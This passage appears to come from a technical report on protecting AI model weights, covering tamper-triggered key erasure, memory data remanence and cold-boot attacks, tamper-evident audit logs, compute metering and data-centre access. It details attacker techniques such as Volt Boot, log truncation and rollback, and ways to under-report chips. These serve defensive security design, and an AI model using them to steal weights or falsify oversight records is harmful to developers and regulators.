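Chips that draw less current generally hold their data longer. This is a problem for battery-backed devices, whose designers will naturally look for chips that draw little current. But the saving is small. In a device whose monitor uses 50 microwatts, the NEC chip would shorten the life of a 1 ampere-hour cell from about 6.4 years to 5.8. That seems worthwhile, since the chip would lose the key almost 300 times as fast.

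It is safest to overwrite the key first and then ground the memory's power supply, because the circuit can't overwrite a memory that has no power. If the overwriting fails, the data still fades once the supply is grounded.

Storing a key in the same memory cells for a long time can also leave traces, because cells that hold one value for long periods can change physically. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) summarises Gutmann's account of this effect, called burn-in, and his *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (2001) gives the technical background. Gutmann suggested leaving a key in one place for no more than several minutes. A root key may stay in the same device for years, so the device should regularly move it or invert its bits.

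### The time available

Erasing the key helps only if the device finishes before the intruder can read it:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{erase}} < t_{\text{reach}}.$$

Suppose a mesh sits 5 mm above the memory chip and a drill advances 10 mm per second, so it reaches the chip 0.5 seconds after it cuts the mesh. The monitor takes 40 ms to detect the cut, about as long as one quick measurement of the enclosure that Immler and colleagues built. If the device then only grounds the chip's power supply, the NEC chip loses its data after 52 ms in total, well before the drill arrives. The Toshiba chip takes over 3.5 seconds, which is too slow. Overwriting the data adds so little time that the total stays at 40 ms with either chip.

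The example understates the defender's chances, because an intruder who has reached the chip still has to connect to it and restore its power without ruining it. But it shows that a faster overwriting circuit makes almost no difference when detection takes most of the time. The speed of erasure doesn't matter if an attack never triggers the sensors.

The data also has to fade far enough. NIST defines a destroyed key as one about whose value nobody can recover any information, and a half-faded key doesn't meet that definition. Skorobogatov considers an intruder who recovers 115 of a key's 128 bits correctly but doesn't know which 13 are wrong. The number of keys to try is

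$$\binom{128}{13} \approx 2 \times 10^{17},$$

which 10,000 computers testing a billion keys per second each could search in about 6 hours. With 25 wrong bits, about 20% of the key, even a hundred times as many computers would need about 8,000 years. Skorobogatov concludes that at least 20% of the cells must lose their values. A 256-bit key gives more margin, since 10% of wrong bits already leaves about $2^{118}$ possibilities.

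This calculation assumes that the memory holds only the key. The standard cipher AES expands each key into a longer series of numbers, and software often keeps the whole series in memory to save time. Halderman and colleagues used the series as an error-correcting code. They could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key within seconds when 10% of the bits in the series had decayed. The tamper response must therefore erase the expanded copies as well as the key.

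### How long does memory outlast its power?

Halderman and colleagues tested ordinary computer memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so a running computer refreshes it many times per second. The researchers filled the memory of six computers made between 1999 and 2007 with a random pattern, cut the power, and counted the wrong bits after various delays. They also cooled some of the memory, and a can of spray for blowing dust off electronics was enough to do this.

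Later work returned to SRAM. *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature* (Hoque, Halseide and colleagues) tested both separate SRAM chips and SRAM built into processors. *SRAM Has No Chill* (Mahmod and Hicks, 2022) studied only built-in SRAM.

| Study | Memory | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halderman and colleagues | DRAM (SDRAM, DDR and DDR2) | Normal operating temperature | All data lost after 2.5 to 35 s |
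| Halderman and colleagues | DRAM | –50 °C | Typically under 1% of bits wrong after 10 minutes |
| Halderman and colleagues | One DRAM module | Liquid nitrogen, about –196 °C | 0.17% wrong after 60 minutes |
| Skorobogatov | Separate SRAM chips | Room temperature | Data held for 12 ms to 13.1 s |
| Hoque and colleagues | Separate and built-in SRAM | –25 °C | Almost all data held for up to 600 ms |
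| Mahmod and Hicks | SRAM built into three ARM processors | Memory's own supply kept on | 100% recovered |

Skorobogatov found that the temperature at which an SRAM chip kept 80% of its data for a minute without power ranged from room temperature for some chips to –50 °C or lower for others. Even chips of the same type from the same manufacturer differed. Some devices treat a drop below –20 °C as tampering, because device makers had long assumed that SRAM holds its data long enough to be a security risk only below that temperature. An alarm at –20 °C is still worth having, but it can't replace measuring the actual chip.

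Mahmod and Hicks's attack, Volt Boot, needs no cooling. Large chips have several power domains, so if someone keeps the memory's domain powered from outside, the rest of the chip can restart while the memory keeps its contents. The 2025 version of *SRAM Has No Chill* also describes an attempt with cooling alone. At –40 °C, after a power cut of a few milliseconds, about half the bits were wrong, which is no better than chance. That disagrees with what Hoque and colleagues found at –25 °C, and the most likely reason is that chips differ as widely as the ones Skorobogatov tested.

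Volt Boot shows that memory may stay powered after a machine is switched off. In a sealed device, the wires that supply power to the key memory therefore have to be inside the security boundary, and the device should overwrite the key instead of relying on the power cut to erase it.

### The weights in HBM

HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, so its contents should also fade gradually. But none of these studies measured HBM, and their figures don't apply to it. Halderman and colleagues found that newer, denser memory tended to lose data faster, but they also noted that manufacturers want memory that holds data longer between refreshes. Until someone measures a particular accelerator's memory, its designer should assume that the weights survive for at least a few seconds.

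HBM is harder to attack than a memory module. It runs hot, which makes its data fade faster once the power is off, and it sits in the same package as the processor under a large heatsink, so an intruder can't cool it quickly or plug it into another computer. The more realistic attack is to cut the power briefly and restart the accelerator with software that reads out the old contents. The root of trust should refuse to start unauthorised firmware, and the authorised firmware should clear the memory before anything else can use it.

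If an intruder did recover the contents, the model might still work with some of its weights wrong, whereas a key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing. In one of the tests at –50 °C, 0.18% of the bits had changed after 80 seconds. At 8 bits per weight, that would alter about 1.4% of the weights. Some changes would be large and could spoil the model's output, but a thief with some skill in training models could probably repair much of the damage.

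### Overwriting 192 GB

The accelerator can overwrite its HBM instead of waiting for it to fade. With 192 GB of memory and a write speed of 8 TB per second, this takes

$$\frac{192 \text{ GB}}{8{,}000 \text{ GB/s}} = 24 \text{ ms}.$$

At a power of 1 kW, it uses 24 joules. These figures are close to those of NVIDIA's B200, which has a nominal 192 GB of memory, a peak memory speed of about 8 TB per second and a maximum power of about 1 kW. The newer B300 has 288 GB at about the same speed and draws up to about 1.4 kW, so it would need 36 ms and 50 joules.

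A real device would take longer, because the peak speed is a theoretical maximum and the memory has to pause for refreshing. The accelerator must also stop its current work, start the erasing program, and clear the smaller memories inside the processor, which hold fragments of the weights. If stopping takes 50 ms and the writing runs at half the peak speed, the B200 needs 98 ms. Reading everything back to check would add more time. The power might be lower than 1 kW, since the accelerator wouldn't be doing any calculations.

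If the power stays on, 98 ms is fast enough, because an intruder needs much longer to open the package. But an intruder can easily unplug the server, and then the energy has to come from a reserve inside the case. In a 48-volt system whose capacitors may fall to 40 volts, supplying 98 joules for one accelerator requires 0.28 farads. Eight accelerators would need 2.2 farads, with wiring that can deliver 8 kW. An engineer could build that, but it is a different kind of component from the 1.25-millifarad capacitor that can supply the energy to erase a key. The reserve would also have to keep the accelerators' cooling and control circuits working for a tenth of a second.

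Overwriting main memory is slower, taking 2 seconds for 1 TB at 500 GB per second. But if the weights are inside a TEE, main memory holds only ciphertext, and the key disappears when the processor loses power. Accelerators could use the same method by encrypting HBM with a key that stayed inside the processor. Erasing the 32-byte key would then have the same effect as overwriting 192 GB, and the capacitor could be tiny. Encrypting and decrypting several terabytes per second would take chip area and power, but for tamper response this would still be the most useful change designers could make to an accelerator.

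### Recovery after a false alarm

Even a good sensor occasionally raises a false alarm. If each of 10,000 servers did so once in ten years, the operator would have nearly three alarms a day, so recovery has to be a routine. After an erasure, it could go like this:

1. An inspector examines the enclosure and the circuit boards, looking for added parts as well as holes, because attestation doesn't cover wiring.
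2. The device restarts with fresh firmware and proves its identity and software to the key service.
3. The device generates a new root key inside its security boundary.
4. The key service sends the model keys in encrypted form, and the device wraps them with the new root key.

The encrypted weights can stay on the disk because the model keys haven't changed. If the alarm also erased the device's identity key, the device can't attest until a technician gives it a new identity at a trusted site.

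After a real intrusion, or one that the inspector can't rule out, the owner should also change the model key and re-encrypt the weights. Re-encrypting 1 TB at 1 GB per second takes about 17 minutes. This helps if the intruder got the old key but hasn't copied the encrypted weights. It doesn't help if he already has both, because he can decrypt his copy with the old key.

Attackers can exploit the recovery process. Someone who can easily set off alarms can keep servers out of service, and an inspector who has seen ten false alarms in a week may approve a machine too quickly. The operator should therefore not let the people who run a machine approve it, and should treat several alarms close together as a possible attack.

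### Destroying the chip instead

Physical destruction can remove what erasing keys leaves behind, including the identity key in the fuses and the plaintext in HBM. It doesn't depend on how long a memory chip retains data, and it leaves nothing to restart. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes eight trials, of which four destroyed the chip, one dislodged it, and three failed or had unclear results.

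Partly destroying a storage device may protect its data less well than erasing it properly. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that bending, cutting or shooting a device may leave parts of it readable with advanced laboratory techniques. They count a device as destroyed only if such techniques can't recover the data.

| | Erasing keys | Destroying the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on disk | Unreadable | Still readable if the keys exist elsewhere |
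| Weights in HBM | Remain until overwritten or faded | Gone if the destruction is complete |
| Identity key in fuses | Remains | Gone if the destruction is complete |
| After a false alarm | Inspection and new keys | A new accelerator |
| Danger to people nearby | None | Possible injury or fire |

The main objection to a destructive device is false alarms. The 10,000 servers in the example would have about 1,000 a year. If each false alarm destroyed a single accelerator, at an assumed price of $40,000, the operator would lose $40 million a year, not counting downtime. The device would also be difficult to ship, insure and repair, and it could destroy the records that show what set it off.

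A company that guards its own weights in its own building gains little from destroying the hardware, because it can erase the keys, overwrite the memory and revoke the identity of a missing chip. Destruction is easier to justify when the machine's owner is the adversary and has months to attack the fuses. Even then, the developer can revoke the identity key as soon as the device stops reporting, which costs far less than destroying it.

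## How can a machine keep a log that an intruder cannot rewrite?

An audit log has to survive a tamper alarm, but it sits on the machine under attack. Cryptography can make it practically impossible to change, remove or reorder old entries without a later reader noticing, though it can't stop someone who controls the disk from wiping it.

### Who writes each record

Several components of an AI server can write to a log, and an intruder who controls one of them can forge that component's entries from then on.

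| Record | Component that writes it | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware measurements at start-up | Hardware root of trust | Someone who extracts its key |
| Attestation results | The outside service that checks the signed report | The service's administrators; someone with a stolen processor key can also obtain a false pass |
| Key releases | Key service | The service's administrators |
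| Models loaded | Program inside the host's TEE | Someone who has broken the TEE, for example with an interposer |
| Enclosure alarms | Supervisory circuit | Someone who reaches the circuit or its sensor wires |
| Power gaps | Supervisory circuit, if it has a battery | The same person |
| Restarts and temperatures | Management controller | Anyone with its administrator password |

Records of key releases are the hardest for an intruder at the server to falsify, because the key service keeps them elsewhere. Records that depend on the host processor are weaker. The DDRop attack makes a processor sign a false start-up measurement. Even a perfect log would then preserve the false value.

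Each component should sign its own entries. If the host's operating system collected them first and then signed the whole file, an administrator could edit an alarm before the signature covered it.

### Chaining the entries

A hash function condenses any amount of data into a short number, usually 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. In a hash chain, the machine hashes each new entry $m_i$ together with the previous hash:

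$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i).$$

The sign $\|$ means that the two are joined end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. Here is a log with three entries and invented two-digit hashes:

| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, key for model A released | 5B |
| 2 | 10:05, lid opened | E0 |
| 3 | 10:07, lid closed | 94 |

Suppose the person who opened the lid wants to hide it. If he changes entry 2 to "10:05, fan replaced", its hash is no longer E0. If he deletes entry 2, entry 3 comes right after an entry with the hash 5B, but the machine calculated entry 3's hash from E0, so it no longer matches. A reader who recalculates the chain will notice either change.

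But anyone can calculate a hash. A careful intruder can recalculate the hashes of all the entries after the change, which makes the new chain as consistent as the old one. In a truncation attack, the intruder cuts off entries 2 and 3 and doesn't need to recalculate anything, because a log that ends with 5B is already valid. The chain exposes only careless tampering unless the reader has a copy of the hash 94 from somewhere else.

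### A key that changes with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, add a secret key that changes after every entry. (A journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, followed in 1999.) The machine shares the first key, $A_1$, with a trusted server. For each entry it calculates a message authentication code over the current hash, then derives the next key:

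$$z_i = \text{MAC}_{A_i}(h_i), \qquad A_{i+1} = H(A_i).$$

After hashing each key to produce the next, the machine erases the old one. The trusted server knows the first key, $A_1$, so it can calculate all the later keys and check every entry's authentication code. An intruder who takes over after entry 3 finds only $A_4$ and can't reverse the hash function to get $A_3$. Such a scheme must ensure that someone who steals the current key can't tamper with earlier entries, a property that Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with defining first.

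The three attacks now go as follows:

- To alter entry 2, the intruder needs a new code made with $A_2$, which no longer exists on the machine.
- If he deletes entry 2, the "lid closed" entry moves up to second place. The server checks it with $A_2$, but the machine made its code with $A_3$, so the check fails.
- If he cuts off entries 2 and 3, entry 1 and its code are still valid. The machine can't continue this log, because the next entry would need $A_2$ and the machine holds $A_4$. But if he then unplugs the machine for good, the log looks the same as if the power had failed just after 10:00.

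In a planned shutdown, the machine writes a special closing entry and erases its last key. An intruder can't produce a valid closing entry at an earlier place in the log, so a valid one shows that no entries were cut from the end. A log without a closing entry is suspicious, but a power failure can also be the reason it's missing.

The protection also has a small gap at the moment of the break-in. If the intruder takes control after the machine writes entry 3 but before it replaces $A_3$, he can rewrite that one entry.

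Schneier and Kelsey also had to prevent someone from deleting the whole log and claiming that it never existed. The machine therefore sends its first key to the trusted server in an encrypted, signed message and adds the server's signed reply to the log. If no valid reply arrives in time, the machine records the failure and closes the log. From then on, the server expects either a proper log or the record of a failed start.

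The scheme can hide entries from some readers, which would be useful to a company that has to show its log to an outsider. The machine encrypts each entry with a key that it derives from $A_i$ and the entry's type, such as "alarm" or "user request". The trusted server can give an inspector only the keys to the alarms. The inspector can still check the whole chain, because the hashes cover the encrypted entries.

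### Checking only the end of the log

To let an inspector check a long log quickly, Schneier and Kelsey have the inspector recalculate the hash chain, then send only the last hash and its code to the trusted server. They reason that a correct code authenticates all the earlier entries too, since the last hash depends on them.

Ma and Tsudik found a flaw in this argument. Suppose the intruder breaks in after entry 3, rewrites entry 2, and recalculates the hashes of entries 2 and 3. He can't correct their codes, so he leaves the old ones. Then he adds an entry 4 with a correct code, using the $A_4$ he found on the machine. The chain is consistent and the last code is valid, so the inspector accepts a false log. The server would discover the fraud only when it received the complete log and checked every code. This full check is worth doing from the start, because it takes little time for a log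 of ordinary size.

Their own remedy also protects against truncation. The machine combines each new code with a running aggregate of all the earlier ones, then erases the individual code. After entry 3, it holds one aggregate covering all three entries. An intruder who wants the log to end after entry 1 needs the aggregate from that point, but he can't recover it from the current one without knowing the erased codes for entries 2 and 3. He can only start a new aggregate, which the server won't accept as a continuation of the old log.

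However, nobody can check one entry without checking all of them. The machine could also keep the individual codes, but in the basic scheme this would let anyone assemble a valid aggregate for a shortened log, so Ma and Tsudik modify the scheme for that case.

They also object that the older design needs at least 64 bytes of storage per entry for the hash and code. They had medical implants and small sensors in mind. An AI server that wrote one entry per second would use about 2 GB a year, which is negligible beside a terabyte of weights.

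### When someone restores yesterday's machine

Evolving keys and aggregates rely on erased data being gone for good. A hostile owner can copy the device's entire storage one day and write it back the next. The device then has the previous day's log, key and aggregate, which all match. This is called a rollback attack, and it works even if the owner can't decrypt the copy.

To detect a rollback, the device needs at least one value that nobody can set back. A monotonic counter provides this with a circuit whose value can only increase and persists without power. If the device increases the counter with every entry, the counter stands at 3 in the example. If the owner then restores an older log that ends with entry 1, the device detects at the next start-up that the log and the counter don't match.

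*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* compares several ways to build such a counter. The most robust one burns a tiny fuse on the chip for each step, but the chip soon runs out of fuses, so this suits only rare events. Flash memory can hold much larger numbers, but it is slow and wears out. If a flash cell tolerates 100,000 writes (an assumed but typical figure), it would last 28 hours at one write per second, or over 11 years at one write per hour.

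Saving the count only once an hour creates another weakness, because an owner who always cuts the power after 59 minutes can keep the saved count from ever rising. The paper suggests rounding the count up at every start-up so that it can't fall behind. This works for a limit on how much a chip may compute, since each restart only brings the owner closer to the limit. It is less suitable for numbering log entries. If the log has reached entry 4,400 when the power fails, and the counter jumps to 5,000 at the next start-up, an owner can remove the last 88 entries and the missing numbers will look like part of the jump.

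A log therefore needs the exact count. The paper's compromise is to save the count to flash every hour and once more when the power fails, using energy stored in a capacitor.

### A log whose keeper may be dishonest

All of these designs assume that the machine can be trusted until somebody breaks into it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the first entry. This assumption suits cases where a regulator or a rival wants to check an AI company's records. Their design relies on outside auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, who repeatedly demand proof that the log's earlier entries are unchanged.

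With a hash chain, such a proof is very long, because the auditor has to recalculate every link. Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree instead. The machine hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash covers the whole log. It signs and publishes the new root each time it adds an entry.

To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the machine sends entry 3 and three hashes, which cover entry 4, entries 1 and 2, and entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them step by step and checks whether the result matches the signed root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed a proof of 3 KB, while a hash chain might have required 800 MB.

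A second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose an auditor has the signed root from when the log had three entries and receives a new root for seven. The machine sends five hashes:

1. one for entries 1 and 2 together
2. one for entry 3
3. one for entry 4
4. one for entries 5 and 6 together
5. one for entry 7

The auditor recalculates the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the signed roots, the first three entries are the same in both versions. If the owner had rolled the log back and continued it differently, he couldn't produce five hashes that fit both roots. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the entries.

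The owner could still keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to customers and the other to the regulator. To catch this, the auditors have to compare the roots they receive, or the owner has to publish each root where everyone sees the same one. Two signed roots that cannot be proved to come from the same log are evidence of fraud.

In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever submits an entry gets a signed root back and must pass it to the auditors at once, so that nobody can later collude with the owner to remove the entry. A key service could take this role for AI servers. It would release the key for the weights, require proof that the release is in the server's log, and withhold the next key if it doesn't receive that proof.

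Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware calculated the signatures. Either rate is far more than a server would need for alarms and key releases. The log can also delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would help a company that has to discard users' data after a fixed period. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in the way Crosby and Wallach describe.

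### Sending the latest hash to a witness

Anyone outside the machine can act as a witness by holding a copy of the log's latest hash, because that one hash covers the entire log up to that point. If a server sends a signed hash every 10 seconds, the messages add up to less than 1 MB per day, and the witness learns nothing about the log's contents.

Suppose the server sends its hash at 10:04:55 and 10:05:05, and an intruder opens the lid at 10:05:00. If the log is a simple hash chain, he has 5 seconds to take control, remove the entry recording the opened lid and let the next message go out as usual. With evolving keys, he can't remove the entry and keep the messages going, because he lacks the key needed to forge a replacement. He has to stop the machine and hope that it looks like a power failure. The witness's records would show when the messages stopped to within 10 seconds, but not whether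 the server had recorded an alarm in that time. The intruder can't change entries made before the last message without being detected. The server can shorten the time he has by sending its hash as soon as an alarm goes off.

The table shows how each protection deals with the three attacks on the example log.

| Protection | Altering entry 2 | Deleting entry 2 | Cutting off entries 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
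| Hash chain alone | Missed if the intruder recalculates the chain | Missed if he recalculates the chain | Missed |
| Chain with evolving keys | Caught | Caught | Missed if the machine stays off |
| Evolving keys with an aggregate | Caught | Caught | Caught, unless he restores an old copy of everything |
| Counter alone | Missed | Caught, unless he inserts a substitute | Caught at the next start-up |
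| Chain with the latest hash held by a witness | Caught | Caught | Caught if the hash of entry 3 had already left |

A witness who holds only a hash can prove that someone destroyed the log but can't restore it. Schneier and Kelsey recommend sending every entry to the trusted server as the machine writes it if the connection is fast and reliable enough, which it usually is in a data centre. They see no way to make the entries survive on the machine itself except with hardware that can write but not erase. They mention that the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through his laboratory's network in the 1980s, attached a printer to a computer for this purpose.

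Machines can also record each other's hashes. In an extension of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, one machine sends its latest hash to another, which enters it in its own log and sends back a hash in return. To change an old entry, an intruder would have to change the logs of all the machines that hold a later hash. This works well against a thief who has broken into one server but is of little use against an owner who controls every server in the building, so at least one of the machines should belong to somebody else.

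### The last moments before the power fails

A new log entry sits in volatile memory until the machine writes it to flash, which takes perhaps a millisecond. If an intruder cuts the power before the write finishes, the entry is lost.

The capacitor that saves the counter can also save the entry, since writing a few hundred bytes takes hardly any energy. An intruder can choose when to cut the power, so the device also has to survive a cut halfway through a write. A common method is to alternate between two places in flash and finish each write with a checksum. At start-up, the device uses the newest complete version. It should keep any incomplete version and mark it as incomplete, because a half-written alarm is still useful to an investigator.

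The order of the steps matters in a tamper response that both erases keys and writes to a log. The device should:

1. overwrite the root key, which takes less than a microsecond
2. write the alarm entry and authenticate it with the log's current key
3. send the new hash to the witness, if the network still works
4. erase the log's key

If the device erased the log's key first, it couldn't authenticate the alarm entry. Writing that entry before erasing the root key would leave the weights exposed for another millisecond, which is harmless in most attacks but has no benefit.

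A separate alarm record is a useful backup to the log. When an alarm goes off, the supervisory circuit can burn a fuse or set a bit in its own small memory without involving the main processor or the log. An intruder who controls the server's software can stop the server from logging the alarm, but can't reverse the fuse. The fuse shows an inspector only that there was an alarm, not when it happened or what caused it. If the log has no matching entry, the log is incomplete.

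### When did it happen?

A hash chain fixes the order of the entries, but their timestamps come from the machine's clock. A quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by about 1.7 seconds after a day and 10 minutes after a year. An intruder can cause larger errors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that someone could slow a clock down or speed it up by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply. The paper suggests continuously correcting the clock for temperature and pressure, and treating abnormal readings of either as tampering.

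A simpler check uses the witness's clock. If a hash reaches the witness at 10:05:05, all the entries it covers must have been written before then. To set an earliest time too, the witness can send the machine a fresh random number to enter in its log. Nobody could have known the number in advance, so every entry after it must have been written after the witness sent it. If an alarm entry comes after a number sent at 10:04:55 and is covered by a hash received at 10:05:05, its time is known to within 10 seconds, even if the machine's own clock is wrong. For entries made while the machine is disconnected, a reader still knows the order but can place them only between the last contact before the gap and the first one after it.

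### Erasing the key that signs the log

After an intrusion, the device can erase the key it uses to authenticate the log, which stops the intruder from adding false entries in the machine's name. Readers can still check the existing entries, because the erased key is only needed to create new codes or signatures. To check the old ones, they need the entries themselves, which can stay on the disk, and a verification key stored elsewhere.

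In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the verification key is the first secret, $A_1$. Anyone who has it can both check the log and forge it, because the same secret produces all the codes. This is acceptable when a bank checks its own devices. But an AI company that kept $A_1$ for its own servers could rewrite their logs. If the regulator kept it instead, the company would have to trust the regulator not to rewrite them.

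Digital signatures avoid this because they are made with a secret key and checked with a different one, which can be public. An ordinary signing key stays the same for years, so an intruder who stole it could sign false entries with old dates. The log therefore needs signatures whose secret key changes over time while the public key stays the same. Jason Holt converted Schneier and Kelsey's scheme to public keys. Ma and Tsudik note that this removes the need for a trusted server and the problem with checking only the end, but doesn't prevent truncation. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) presents publicly verifiable schemes of this kind for machines that have little computing power and no physical protection.

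### Logs of how a model was trained

Some researchers want accelerators to record the training itself, as well as events around the model, so that a company or a state could prove to outsiders how much computation it used and for what. Governments have set reporting thresholds based on the amount of computation, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a former US executive order.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed training transcripts, for which a developer saves snapshots of the model's weights during training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists them as one possible way to measure training. They fit well with a tamper-evident log because the developer can keep the snapshots and log only their hashes, and after that it can't swap one snapshot for another. If a developer saves a 1 TB model every hour for 90 days, the 2,160 snapshots take up over 2,000 TB, but their hashes take up only 69 KB.

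An inspector could later ask for two neighbouring snapshots and the training data used between them, repeat that hour of training, and check whether the first snapshot turns into the second. This would link the snapshot to the data and the amount of computation that the developer claims, whereas the hash alone would prove only that the snapshot existed by a certain time. The inspector would have to allow for small rounding differences between chips, and would need powerful hardware and access to the weights, which a developer will be reluctant to give.

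The main proposal in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* reveals much less. Each accelerator has a meter that counts its operations and a security module with its own key pair. The module signs the meter's readings, and the outside party checks the signatures with the public key, which it received before the counting started. Today's chips already count operations, memory accesses and data sent between chips so that engineers can find errors and improve performance, but the user can reset these counters. A secure meter would count much the same things without letting the user reset it.

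Operation counts don't show whether a chip was training a model, running one or simulating the weather. The paper suggests inferring this from patterns, such as the number of accelerators working together, a steady high load and the typical rhythm of communication between them. An owner who wants to mislead the outside party has several options:

- adding pointless calculations so that the pattern looks different
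- dividing the work among several data centres or cloud companies
- reporting only some of the chips

Leaving out chips is probably the easiest way to falsify a report, because every signature in the incomplete report is genuine. One defence is for each accelerator to verify and record the identity of every other accelerator it exchanges data with. A missing chip would then still appear in its neighbours' logs. The owner could try to avoid this by passing data through the host processors instead of the direct links, though this would be slower.

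These are still proposals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists verifying computing workloads, proving that a model came from a claimed training run, and building anti-tamper hardware as unsolved problems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2025) describes the physical security of existing trusted execution environments as inadequate when the machine's operator is the adversary. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (2026) controls who may load a model but doesn't record how the model was trained.

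Signing is the easiest part, because the cryptography has existed since the 1990s. A meter that the owner can't bypass and a chip list that the owner can't shorten are much harder to build.

### Honest entries about a dishonest world

A valid log proves that nobody has changed the entries since the machine wrote them. It doesn't prove that the machine recorded every event or that the entries were true. Kelsey made the same point on a mailing list, warning that such logs work only if the machine records events truthfully (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*).

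An event can be missing from the log for several reasons. A fine needle may slip through the mesh without triggering the sensor, so the supervisory circuit has no signal to pass on. An intruder may also take over the software before it writes the entry. Schneier and Kelsey describe a more cunning version, in which the intruder breaks in without leaving a trace and then stages a fake attack several hours later. The log records the precise time of the fake attack, and an investigator who relies on it will wrongly trust everything before that time.

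The log protects false entries as well as true ones. If someone feeds a meter half the real number of operations, the security module will put a valid signature on the wrong total. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can remove it afterwards without detection.

If the log has to contain an entry every 10 seconds, even when nothing happens, a reader can at least see when the machine stopped recording. The best check on completeness is to compare records from components that an intruder would have to corrupt separately. If the key service released the key for a model 12 times and the servers recorded loading it 11 times, somebody should look for the twelfth copy. If a server's electricity meter shows a week of heavy load and its accelerators record almost no operations, one of the records is wrong. If the lid alarm went off at 10:05,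 the record of who was in the room at that time can help tell a repair from a break-in, as long as the same person doesn't control both records.

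## How does physical access in a data centre differ from access to a sealed device?

In a guarded data centre, door records and cameras show who was in the room when an alarm went off, and guards limit how long an intruder can work on a machine. A sealed device held by an adversary has only its own sensors and log. Most AI servers fall between these two cases, and the protection they need depends largely on whose building they are in.

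### Four settings

A developer can run its model in a data centre that it or its cloud provider owns, or in a colocation site, where a company puts its own servers in somebody else's building and pays for space, power and cooling. Some customers want the model on their own premises. In the extreme case, the weights go into a sealed device that an adversary owns.

| Setting | Who can touch the machine | Time alone with it | Who would notice | Whom the developer trusts |
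|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own data centre | The provider's technicians and visiting vendors | Minutes, but repeatedly | Guards, colleagues and the provider's monitoring | The provider and its staff |
| Colocation site | The tenant's technicians and the landlord's staff, with other tenants nearby | Minutes to hours | The landlord's guards and the tenant's remote monitoring | The tenant and the landlord |
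| Customer's premises | The customer's staff and anyone they let in | Days to years | Possibly nobody, if the customer is the thief | The customer |
| Sealed device in hostile hands | Its owner | Unlimited | Only the device | The device's maker |

In the first two settings, an attacker has to avoid people who want to stop the attack. On a customer's premises, the people on site may be the attackers, so a lid alarm that rings in the customer's security office is of little use to the developer. The alarm has to reach the developer or trigger a response inside the machine.

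In a colocation facility, the landlord's guards can check a visitor's badge, but they may not know whether his employer sent him to open that particular server, and the tenant, who does know, isn't on site. A locked cage around the tenant's racks helps, though the landlord will normally want a key for emergencies.

Guards also reduce what the hardware has to withstand. If they reach an intruder within ten minutes, a case that takes twenty minutes to open is good enough. A sealed device in an attacker's possession may have to withstand many months of attacks.

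### From delivery to disposal

Suppose a cloud provider buys 1,000 servers for its own data centre. The servers leave the factory in sealed crates, and the provider checks the seal numbers on arrival. The seals reveal tampering in transit, but not a part, such as an interposer, that a supplier added before closing the crate. An X-ray could show the part if the provider examines the right server. If one server contains an interposer and the provider X-rays 50 at random, it has a 5% chance of finding it. Sampling works much better against a flaw that every unit shares, such as a chip that accepts unsigned firmware.

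At installation, technicians record the identities of the server's processors and accelerators and request its first attestation. This gives the key service a reference for which chips the server should contain. The reference protects against someone swapping the machine later, but it is based on whatever hardware arrived, including any interposer already installed.

Some months later a fan fails. The repair takes ten minutes, and on many servers a technician can replace a fan while the machine runs, so the weights are in memory while his hands are inside the case. An escort and a log entry show that he had a legitimate reason to be there, but he could also do something else during the repair.

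Replacing a memory module is riskier, because the technician is already working where an interposer would be installed. The server can read the new module's serial number, but that number is stored in an ordinary memory chip that a forger can copy. An accelerator's identity is harder to forge because its key is stored in fuses. If a failed accelerator goes back to the manufacturer, the key goes with it, so the provider should stop trusting that key before sending the accelerator back.

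When the provider disposes of a server, it erases the keys, wipes or shreds the drives and sells what remains. It also has to revoke any certificate that identifies the server as its own. Otherwise, the buyer can run the server elsewhere and still present it as a machine in the provider's data centre.

### Why a lid alarm isn't enough

Repairs are frequent in a large data centre. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, reports that hardware failures in AI data centres occur daily and sometimes hourly. If an operator has 10,000 servers and opens each one twice a year (assumed figures), lid alarms will go off about 55 times a day. Investigating each alarm for ten minutes would take about nine hours a day. If one opening a year is malicious, the guards would have to find it among 20,000, and they would probably stop checking carefully long before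 it happened.

An authorised maintenance mode changes the response to the alarm without switching the sensors off. For a failed memory module, it could work like this:

1. A manager who won't take part in the repair approves it for one server and a limited time, such as 10:00 to 10:30.
2. The operator moves the server's work to another machine. The server clears its memory, erases its root key and logs the start of maintenance.
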